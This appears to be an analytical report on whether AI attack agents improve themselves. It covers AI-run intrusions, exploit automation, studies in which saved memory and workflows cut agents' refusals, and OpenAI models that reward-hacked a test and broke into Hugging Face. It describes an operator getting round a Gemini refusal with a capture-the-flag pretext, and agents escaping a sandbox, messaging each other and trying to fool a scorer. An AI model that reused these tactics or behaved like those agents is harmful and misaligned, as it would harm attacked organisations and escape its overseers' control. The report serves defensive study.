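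Separating the two causes properly would take an older and a newer frontier model, each tested with and without self-improvement at the same total cost. If s(M, 1) is the score of model M with self-improvement and s(M, 0) its score without, the important question is whether

s(new, 1) − s(new, 0)

is as large as the same difference for the old model. The targets would have to be ones that the new model can't already solve, which rules out most CTF benchmarks. Several complete runs would show how much of the difference is chance, and a second set of targets would show whether the improvement carries over.

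Parts of this design already exist. *From Controlled to the Wild* recommends comparing repeated attacks on the same target with and without memory of earlier runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) combines up to four models with four sets of scaffolding and repeats every task four times, for 35,472 attempts in its main comparison. But it uses general agent tasks and doesn't measure self-improvement in hacking. Fan and colleagues come closest to this design, but they use only open models and don't test whether a revised agent does better on a new target.

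## What real attackers have been seen to do

Self-revising agents such as CyberEvolver have improved against practice targets, but published accounts of real attacks from November 2025 to November 2026 contain no clear case of an agent that improved from one attack to the next. The clearest example of an attacker learning from an earlier attempt involves a person. Attackers have, however, written malware that changes its own code, run agents that change plans during an intrusion, and given AI more and more of the work.

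| Case | Published | What the evidence shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTFLUX malware | November 2025 | Mutation |
| PROMPTSTEAL malware | November 2025 | Fresh commands, no use of results |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | November 2025 | Adjustment within an attack |
| Credential theft in under six hours | September 2026 | Adjustment within an attack |
| Automated exploitation of patched flaws | November 2026 | The same procedure repeated on new flaws |
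| Campaigns tracked by Unit 42 | November 2026 | Automation |
| Five Swiss cases | November 2026 | Probably adjustment within an attack |

(The table leaves out the OpenAI agent that broke into the development platform Hugging Face in summer 2026, because no malicious operator directed it.)

### Malware that asks a model for code

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families that used AI in new ways. It had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. PROMPTFLUX, which rewrites itself to avoid antivirus software, was one of the two experimental families. In one version, its author had switched off the rewriting function.

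APT28, a hacking group that Google links to the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine to collect documents and information about victims' computers. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL used the same Qwen model that the Princeton-led team had tested, but for a much simpler task. The malware sent the model fixed prompts written by people and ran the commands it returned "blindly", in Google's word. The model never received the results of its commands, so it couldn't correct mistakes during an attack or learn from them for the next one. PROMPTSTEAL did improve over time, with newer samples better disguised, but Google attributes this to continued development.

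A later example came closer to being an agent. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and carries out the action the model returns. Because each action depends on the current screen, the malware adapts within a session. The operator supplies the goal, and Google does not describe the malware reusing information from one phone on another.

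In a case from the 2025 report, a China-linked operator asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the operator had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The operator then presented the request as part of a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise and got a useful answer. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the operator "appeared to learn from this interaction" and used the same pretext for other kinds of attack work. The model did not change, whereas a self-evolving agent would have kept the lesson itself instead of relying on the operator to remember it.

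### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of an agent carrying out most of an intrusion. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The AI looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimated that it did 80–90% of the tactical work independently. A later Anthropic analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the attackers provided strategic direction and that a human directed the final transfer of data out of the victim's network. The 80–90% is a share of the labour and gives little idea of who made the important decisions, since a single choice of target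 could matter more than thousands of automated scans.

When the agent encountered unfamiliar systems inside a network, it changed its approach without waiting for instructions. This adaptation is more impressive than anything the 2025 malware did.

The attackers had about 30 targets, so they could have studied the early failures and corrected the scaffolding, or had the agent do so, before moving on to the next organisation. Guru and colleagues describe no such change and don't compare the agent's earlier and later performance. We can't tell from a handful of successes out of 30 whether the agent improved.

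### Scaffolding as a sign of a dangerous attacker

Guru and colleagues used this campaign to argue that the scaffolding will increasingly separate the most dangerous attackers from the others. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm.

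The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. The correlation for technical skill was almost the same, at 0.28. Guru and colleagues conclude that the espionage group stood out because of how it had connected the model to tools and made it chain many stages of an attack.

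This is plausible, and it fits the benchmark results in which the same model scored very differently in different scaffolding. But the evidence comes mainly from one group. The study didn't rate the scaffolding of all 832 accounts and check whether better scaffolding went with higher scores. The best predictor of a high score was using the model to move between machines inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The espionage group's score also includes points for impact, so it ranked first partly because it succeeded against important targets.

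The finding matters for self-improvement because an attacker with elaborate scaffolding has more parts to improve. In this case, though, people built the scaffolding, and the analysis contains no evidence that the agent revised it.

Most of the 832 banned accounts did something much simpler: 69% used Claude to develop tools or other resources for an attack, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network. A person who runs a model's program elsewhere may learn a lot from the result, but the result reaches the model only if the person comes back and describes it.

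### Credential theft in under six hours

Google's September 2026 report described a faster operation that needed less human work. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a financially motivated attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign to steal login details in less than six hours. The attacker worked from another organisation's compromised cloud account and collected thousands of credentials.

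The attacker supplied a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions for the agents. The AI then built the system, managed the search for vulnerable targets and fixed problems as they came up. Fixing problems during the run is another example of adjustment. The speed is striking, but speed alone does not show that an agent improves from one attempt to the next.

The prepared instructions are the part most relevant to learning, because the agents read them at the start of a campaign and they could work like the written "Lesson" in the earlier programming example. If the attacker had revised them after each campaign, later agents would have benefited from earlier failures. ITPro reports that the instructions were ready at the start and doesn't mention any earlier version. Even if there was one, a person may have made the changes. That would still improve the attacks, but it wouldn't make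 the agent self-evolving in the strict sense.

### Turning patches into attacks

As of that September report, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that two months later it had. Google's analysts found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet.

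The exploit_agent system took advantage of the time between the release of a security update and its installation. When a developer repairs a flaw, anyone who compares the old and new code may be able to work out what was wrong, and every organisation that hasn't installed the update still has the flaw. The system watched popular web applications for such updates. Its language models looked for the flaw, wrote a program to exploit it and ran that program against targets, without a person approving the steps.

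People still set the system up and gave it access to several commercial and locally run models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a comment in the configuration file describing the system as a "pilot", so it may have been at an early stage. The server also held data stolen from victims, apparently mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. The stolen data doesn't show how often exploit_agent succeeded, because the server held other attack programs too, including some for guessing passwords. Google did not disclose the number of victims (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

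News reports differ on how much of the attack was automatic. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". The sentence he quotes from Google is narrower and covers "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". An intruder must then find something worth taking, and it is unclear from Google's sentence whether a human or the AI did this.

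Of all these cases, exploit_agent had the best conditions for learning. An attacker can usually reset a popular web application between attempts and can often tell whether an exploit worked. The laboratory tests in which repeated attempts and self-revision raised scores had similar conditions. Google also thinks that working on patched flaws may be a more efficient use of language models than searching for unknown ones, because there is a limited amount of code to examine.

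The published descriptions don't include a learning step, in which the result of one exploit changes how the system writes the next. Such a system can still become more dangerous every month. If it keeps its working exploits, its collection grows with each new patch, which changes its tools (T in the notation used earlier). But this growth comes from software developers publishing patches, and the system may not get any better at writing exploits.

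Attackers who trust whatever a model writes would also collect a lot of useless code. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two serious flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An agent that stored these as successes would make itself worse, for the same reason that a poor verifier harms training in the laboratory.

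Other attackers have quickly exploited patched flaws without a system as automated as exploit_agent. Riley describes a campaign that began four days after the disclosure of two flaws in print-management software and hit hundreds of organisations. The security company that tracked it believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. That would mean the models helped with preparation, but it isn't evidence that the attack program itself learned.

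### Agents in wider use

By November 2026 attackers no longer had to build such systems themselves. Google saw several groups use freely available penetration-testing agents in real intrusions. These agents can find and exploit simple weaknesses and, as Markovic notes, change tactics depending on how the target responds. Google's analysts say the agents "trade stealth for velocity" because they leave a lot of traffic and other traces, which makes them easy to notice.

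Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a similar finding. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers deployed autonomous agents to automate intrusions on several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. In their summary, the researchers identify the automation as what is new and do not mention agents improving between campaigns.

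The same week, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of the five succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Swiss cybersecurity agency attributes the attacks to agents that find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own. Nobody has identified the attackers, so little is known about what the people behind the agents did.

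The agency says that such agents switch methods when defences respond, which is adjustment. But this describes the type of agent in general, and the agency has not published a record of what happened in each of the five attacks. The four successes in five also shouldn't be read as a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is more likely to notice and report an attack that got in than one that failed early.

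Italian and British agencies reported the same pattern that week. Italy's incident response team had seen agents break into many systems within a few hours and adapt within seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says the attacks exploit old weaknesses, such as missing or default passwords, but are now faster, more persistent and cheaper. Persistence alone does not show that an agent is learning, since it may only be repeating itself.

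### What Google means by Stage 5

Google uses a series of numbered stages to describe how much of an attack AI carries out. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that Google's analysts now put the threat at Stage 5. He describes this as the stage at which AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. (The "lifecycle stages" are the parts of an attack, such as finding a weakness or stealing data, and have nothing to do with the numbered scale.)

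So a Stage 5 attack can still involve people. Google described exploit_agent as having no human in the loop, which refers to the cycle from a new patch to an attempted break-in. That cycle ran on its own, but an operator set up the whole operation and presumably wanted the stolen data.

The scale also doesn't measure self-improvement. An agent could run an entire attack alone without learning from its mistakes, and one that learns from each attempt could still need a person to approve every command. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes automation, which follows a predictable procedure, from autonomy, which requires a system to adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee. Even autonomy in this sense only requires the system to adapt while it is working, not to remember anything afterwards.

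When Google announced the November report, it said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". In the same announcement, John Hultquist, chief analyst of its threat intelligence group, said that attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, and mostly weren't using groundbreaking new methods.

These statements are compatible because they address who does the work and what the work is, respectively. Hultquist's is more useful for judging whether attack agents are improving. If attackers can get in through known flaws, they can succeed with an agent that has learned nothing, so they have less reason to spend money on making it learn. They can gain more by running the same agent against many more organisations. But known flaws are also the easiest to practise on, so agents could improve quickly if organisations became harder to break into.

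In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have stopped them. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited, previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That count covers all attackers, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from AI.

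### Signs of practice before an attack

Google's May 2026 report comes closest to public evidence of deliberate improvement. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with agents together with deliberately vulnerable test systems. Its analysts write that this "suggests an interest" in making AI-written exploits more reliable before using them. The attackers may have been practising on resettable targets, as the Princeton-led team expected.

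Google's evidence only suggests self-evolution. Testing and repairing a program before use is ordinary software development and doesn't have to change the agent that wrote it. To show self-evolution, Google would need evidence that the agent wrote better exploits for other flaws afterwards.

The same report describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google's analysts say this gave the group a more robust collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. As with exploit_agent, the attacker's stock of tools improved, but it is unclear whether the AI got better at making them.

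In another case, a group with suspected links to China connected an attack agent to a persistent memory system and used it against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. According to Google, the memory kept track of the target's exposed systems so the agent could decide what to do next. This is similar to the memory layer that Lovelace and colleagues added to PentestGPT. Such a memory would be of little use against another company unless the agent also saved more general lessons.

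Google has seen some attackers experiment with giving their models a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, reported to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. The model reads these cases while it works, which may help it find flaws it would otherwise miss. But the cases record other people's discoveries, so the agent isn't learning from its own successes and failures.

### Why a learning agent would be hard to see

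All these reports are limited to what the reporting organisations can observe. Anthropic sees the use of its own models, while Google sees the use of Gemini and also investigates break-ins. Neither can watch an attacker run an open-weight model on private computers. exploit_agent used some locally run models, and Google learned how it worked because the operator had left a server exposed. A more careful operator with the same system might have gone undetected.

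Detection is therefore more likely to catch noisy and careless attackers. Attackers can be hard to detect even when they use a commercial model. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that the 2025 espionage campaign looked to Anthropic like thousands of small, plausible security tasks. An attacker's attempt to improve an agent could also look legitimate, since honest security researchers test agents on practice systems and ask models to review failures.

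The statistics have similar problems. In Anthropic's study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify them, so the figures describe well-documented misuse of one company's models.

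Even the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques could hide learning. All 13,873 of Guru and colleagues' observations fitted its existing categories, but they complain that it has none for the behaviour they considered most dangerous, which is an agent linking the stages of an attack on its own or changing direction in real time. Learning between attacks would be even harder to record this way, because it isn't an action against a victim.

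Several of the organisations also sell protection against attacks, which gives them an incentive to make attackers sound advanced. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces Google's November findings and promotes a Google security product alongside them. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) treats the espionage campaign as proof that companies need an "immediate shift" in their security. This incentive makes the lack of a learning agent in their reports a little more informative, because a company with clear evidence of one would have a strong reason to publicise it.

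But it is only evidence about what they have seen. Suppose ten groups were privately improving their agents, and each had an independent 5% chance of exposing this in a given year. The chance that none of them did so that year would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 5% is invented, but the real figure could well be low, since an attacker can train or revise an agent without contacting a victim.

Victims of a self-improving agent would see only that it had become more capable, which could have other explanations. The operator might have switched to a newer model or downloaded someone else's better scaffolding. The Swiss agency says the number of AI attack tools freely available online has nearly doubled since October, so attackers have many ways to improve without learning anything themselves. Investigators would need the operator's own files to tell these explanations apart, including an earlier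 and a later version of the agent and a record of the failures that led to the change.

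## How malicious use differs from unforeseen harm

The attackers in these reports intended the harm they caused, but self-improvement can also make an agent harmful when nobody wants it to. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for self-evolution that takes a direction an agent's designers did not intend and leads to undesirable or harmful results. In their simplest example, a customer-service agent remembers its past conversations and the ratings customers gave. Refunds tend to earn high ratings, so the agent starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. The company loses money even though nobody has attacked it and the agent's ratings are excellent.

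Testing such an agent before release won't reveal the problem, because the agent becomes unsafe only afterwards. The company also has little control over what the agent learns, since it learns from whatever work it gets.

### Four questions

| Question | Malicious use | Misevolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wants the harm? | The operator | Nobody who builds or runs the agent |
| Who runs the improvement loop? | The attacker, or an agent working for the attacker | An agent working for an ordinary user or company |
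| What does the feedback reward? | Successful attacks | Something useful, such as passed tests or satisfied customers |
| Which remedy can work? | Limits on access to the model, and better defence of targets | Changes to the loop, such as checks on what the agent saves |

Whoever runs the improvement loop decides which fixes stay in place. A company can keep a safety check in its agent's memory, but an attacker who controls the software can delete that check. Defenders therefore have to rely on things the attacker doesn't control.

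A more reliable signal of success would make an attack agent more dangerous. The Princeton-led team's agent got its feedback from a flag checker. The refund agent, by contrast, goes wrong because ratings are a poor measure of what the company wants, so better feedback would make it safer.

### Safety after each kind of self-improvement

To test changes to the model itself, Shao and colleagues compared open models before and after self-training. All four Qwen models trained with Absolute-Zero became less safe, although the coding problems they set themselves contained nothing openly harmful. When the team trained two of them for 200 steps and tested them every ten, safety fell gradually throughout. SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks based on its own recent failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but carried out the instructions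 and clicked on the websites afterwards.

To test the effect of memory, the team had SE-Agent, running on a large Qwen coding model, complete three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the saved strategies to 54.4% with them, while the rate at which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with saved strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced code that the test counted as harmful.

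A second memory test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. Averaged over the models, 71.8% of the answers were unsafe, while no model gave an unsafe answer without the history. In one case, a patient had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The team classes this as reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. The term usually refers to behaviour in training or testing, but here the agent was already in use.

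In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A single lucky success can apparently cause a collapse that would otherwise take many steps of training, although the team checked only ten test questions at each point.

In the tool test, eight models received 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write and store a small program, and the second was one where careless use of that program could create a security hole. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% to 76%. The stored program was itself flawed in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% it was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

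The team also tested whether agents would refuse outside software that looked useful but contained hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of 371 samples.

In the workflow test, AFlow searched for 20 rounds for a workflow that did better on ordinary programming problems. The workflow it found produces three separate solutions and then selects from them. With this workflow, the refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which was often the more harmful one.

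Repetition may explain much of that fall. Suppose the model refuses each of the three attempts 36.3% of the time, and the workflow counts as a refusal only if all three are refused. If the attempts were independent, the workflow's refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not independent, because a model refuses some requests far more readily than others, so repetition probably doesn't explain all of the fall. But repeated attempts can lower the refusal rate just as they raise pass@k for an attacker, even if the model is as likely to refuse each attempt as before.

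### Remedies that partly worked

The team also tried some simple remedies. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as reference material and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to consider safety.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of programming strategies | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
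| Memory of programming strategies | Harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Histories of actions and feedback | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

These instructions undid between a fifth and two-fifths of the damage. Extra safety training after self-training helped one Absolute-Zero model even less. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A warning about outside software worked much better, raising the best model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69%. The team also proposed scanning agent-written programs before storing them and checking them again before reuse, but did not test this.

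### How far later tests support the results

Shao and colleagues wrote the histories in the 40-case memory test themselves, so the test shows how agents respond to a misleading history, but not how often they would build one up in ordinary use. They report similar results from smaller-scale tests in which the agent accumulated its own history in simulated conversations.

The test also relied partly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models being tested, to judge which answers were unsafe. A human judged the answers too, and Gemini had the highest unsafe rate, so the judging doesn't seem to have been biased in its favor.

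In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models. The study comes from the same Shanghai laboratory and Shao is among the researchers, so it is not an independent replication. Unsafe answers in the 40-case test rose from an average of 12.5% without the history to 66.4% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in either condition. The other ten models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of the customer-service cases once they had the history.

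In the new test, the same ten models were unsafe in 40% to 80% of the sales cases even without the history, whereas in 2025 no model gave an unsafe answer without it. Either newer models behave worse in these cases or the judging, done this time by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, had become stricter. A safety reminder lowered the average unsafe rate with the history from 66.4% to 53.2%, but made one model slightly worse.

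Unsafe reuse of tools averaged 43%, down from 65.5% in the first study. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero for every model before self-evolution, but it had to be zero because they count only cases where the agent reuses a stored tool, and the agents had not yet stored any. A fair comparison would have the agent write a new program for the second task and check how often that program was unsafe. Without that comparison, the tool results show that agents write and use insecure programs, but not that storing them makes matters worse.

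*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at another institution, provides stronger evidence that memory reduces safety. The group gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only, using Agent Workflow Memory, one of the methods that barely improved performance in the web-browsing study by Ye and colleagues. Unsafe behaviour increased in all 21 combinations of model and test. The average success rate rose from 47% to 59% on a set of harmful web-browsing requests, from 49% to 52% on a second web test, and from 22% to 30% on harmful household instructions.

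Zhao and colleagues also checked whether longer prompts alone could make agents carry out more harmful requests. With ReasoningBank, the other memory method from the web-browsing study, five of the models carried out an average of 53% of the harmful web requests, compared with 41% without notes. Replacing the notes with an equal length of extra instructions brought the figure to 43%, so the content of the notes seems to matter. The researchers think it encourages agents to act, because notes from successful tasks describe how to finish a job but seldom include when to refuse one.

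Part of the increase, though, came about because the notes fixed formatting errors that had kept some agents from carrying out harmful instructions. This was the main reason in 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model. In those cases the agent may have become more competent without becoming less cautious. Better workflows had the same effect in the Princeton-led experiment, where they nearly eliminated format errors.

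Self-modification does not always make an agent less safe. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions. The team then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tried to manipulate them with hidden commands in 30 web pages. All four were at least slightly harder to manipulate than before. Attacks on the weakest model succeeded 33% of the time, down from 53%, while two of the others improved by only one case out of 30. Much of the discussion on Moltbook at the time was about security, so the agent may have absorbed good advice, and different reading might have made it less safe.

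### Harm that needs no harmful request

Most of this evidence concerns how agents respond to harmful requests. Refusal rates fell after self-training, after memory accumulation and after workflow optimisation. The self-improvement in these tests had no malicious aim, and the harm depends on someone later asking for malicious code. The refund agent and the insecure tools, however, can cause harm during ordinary work.

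*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for unforeseen harm in agents that save successful procedures as reusable "skills". In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a routine that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the leaking routine again.

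Each trial alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agents and learning methods they tried saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them for the new tasks, and 15 caused harm. On average, the agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the new tasks, compared with 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones.

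Nearly all the unforeseen harm in this experiment therefore began as deliberate misuse. In a closer study of two combinations, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. The 16.0% came from agents that had seen no malicious tasks and is much higher than the overall 1.5%, so harmless experience may be riskier for some agents than the average suggests.

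Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience makes an agent more likely to carry out a harmful request, while Mao and colleagues found that it rarely makes an agent cause harm when the request is harmless. These findings are compatible, and together they suggest that misevolution is often dangerous because of the people who use the agent afterwards.

Mao and colleagues tested a remedy that removes unsafe steps from a skill when the agent saves it, and retires skills that later lead to harm. On one agent, it cut harm in later benign tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but success on openly malicious tasks fell only from 70.4% to 66.0%. Cleaning up the agent's memory protects later users, but it doesn't prevent someone from asking for harm directly.

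The protection also reduced the agent's completion rate on later harmless tasks from 53% to 41%. A gentler version kept completion at 52% and still held the harm to 5.3%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added records of refusals to an agent's memory. The agent became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for answers to the test. The models did what a malicious attacker would do, but they did it without being asked to, and the causes look much more like misevolution than malicious use.

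OpenAI blames reward hacking, which it says occurs in all of today's leading models. In the ExploitGym test, the agents looked for a way to pass without writing the required exploits. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour before. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent went outside the interface, changed the time and received the reward. Such out-of-bounds behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

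Tasks that may have been impossible made things worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in OpenAI's version of the test, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed after finding a way to exchange messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join these exchanges the longer they worked.

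The 93% figure is good evidence of when the agents started looking for another way to pass. It doesn't explain why they broke the rules instead of giving up, which OpenAI attributes to what training had rewarded. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the company's own review, and a rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. A firmer test would train a second model without those rewards and compare the two.

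METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't confirm OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI describes agents that tried to find or steal solutions, whereas METR concludes that their main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR found that they knew the attack was outside their task.

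Whether this incident counts as self-evolution depends on the definition. Shao and colleagues' formula would include it, because training revised the model using its attempts and the feedback it received. But that formula would also cover almost any model trained by rewarding good outcomes. Lin and colleagues require the agent itself to determine when and what to change. OpenAI chose the tasks, set the rewards and ran the training, so the incident doesn't qualify under their definition. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, count only updates inside the agent's own loop and mostly leave out ordinary model training. They discuss the incident, but say that self-evolution "is not itself the failure mechanism".

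That seems right for the training, but the agents' messages are closer to self-evolution. One agent's discovery could help others that started later, and no human decided what they should pass on. If the group counts as one agent, it had a memory that outlasted any single attempt and changed what it could do. But the memory existed only because the agents were already willing to break the rules, so it explains how far the incident went better than why it began.

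The answers to the four questions are mixed. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the harm, but the company ran the improvement loop. The feedback was meant to reward solved tasks but sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI can change the rewards, and it says it is adding automatic checks that discourage unsafe behaviour during training, along with thresholds for stepping in. It also found that the instructions and software around its Codex product cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems during the test by more than 99%. Such instructions help when the operator wants the agent to behave, but an attacker would leave them out.

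### Where the categories meet

An agent that has accidentally lost some of its refusals is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. The effect may be largest for commercial models, where refusals can be an obstacle. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused every Cybench task. An attacker who runs an open model gains less from an accidental loss of refusals because there are other ways to remove them.

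Saved skills can also help a misuser directly. In 17 of the 21 combinations Mao and colleagues tested, learning from experience made agents more likely to complete malicious tasks. With one method, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks rose from 56% to 80%. The tasks covered harmful computer use in general, not only hacking. Still, the result suggests that the same learning method can both help a misuser and endanger ordinary users.

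Outsiders can also exploit a self-improving agent whose owner intends no harm, for example by hiding malicious code in software the agent adopts. Lin and colleagues describe a similar danger for memory. An agent that keeps whatever helps it finish tasks will tend to forget warnings and constraints, which seldom help, and may keep useful-looking entries that an attacker planted.

Attackers can also learn from an accident. OpenAI expects them to adopt groups of cooperating agents like the one in the July incident and refine these groups for deliberate use, which it calls a credible near-term threat. The agents in that incident came from one of the most advanced laboratories and included a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so attackers may have to wait for comparable models. They would not need to repeat the training mistake, because they could tell their agents to attack.

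### Whether to keep them apart

Treating malicious use and unforeseen harm as one problem could lead to the wrong remedy. Checks on saved skills sharply reduced harm to later users but did almost nothing about malicious requests. Refusing service to malicious customers would not have stopped the refund agent, because no malicious customer was involved. Merging the categories would also make the evidence easy to misread. For example, the drop in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% is not evidence that an agent can teach itself to hack.

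The argument against separating malicious use from unforeseen harm is that a single chain of events can cross between them several times. Chen and colleagues object to classifications that split a causally connected incident into pieces. They would instead trace a piece of stored information from the task that produced it to the action it later influenced, checking at each step whether the agent is using it more widely than it should. Information that was harmless when the agent saved it can become dangerous when the agent reuses it in another setting, so asking who was malicious may miss the step where things went wrong.

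An attacker benefits when an agent solves more tasks and when it refuses less often. If the same self-improvement had both effects, an evaluation limited to one category would miss one of them and understate the risk.

The distinction works best when applied to each step rather than to a whole incident. In the example of the leaking setup routine, the first user misuses the agent, and the second user suffers harm that nobody in the second task intended. The agent could have refused the first request. If it did not, a check on the saved skill could still have protected the second user.

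## What risk assessments and defenders can do with these findings

Before releasing a model, a company that wants to limit deliberate misuse can estimate how much an attacker could improve the model's performance, then decide who gets access. It can't change the attacker's improvement loop. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators add attempts and rounds until scores stop rising, and show that they have stopped. They also recommend assessing resettable and stateful targets separately.

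### When a tester can stop

The number of rounds is easier to handle. The Princeton-led team tested limits up to twice the number of rounds at which the gains stopped, so it could be fairly sure that the limit no longer mattered.

The number of attempts is harder to choose, because the formula for diminishing returns that fits the team's results has no ceiling below 100%. Suppose a tester stops once doubling the attempts adds less than one percentage point. By the formula, going from 500 attempts to 1,000 still adds slightly more than a point, so this tester would need over 1,000 attempts per task. A thousand attempts at each of the 36 test tasks would cost about $1,100 at the Princeton-led team's prices, or $360,000 at the $10 per run that AISI paid for long runs of stronger models.

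Real scores may flatten much sooner, but a tester can't learn that from ten attempts. It seems more practical to fix a budget, publish the full curve of scores up to that budget, and state how much the last doubling of the budget raised the score.

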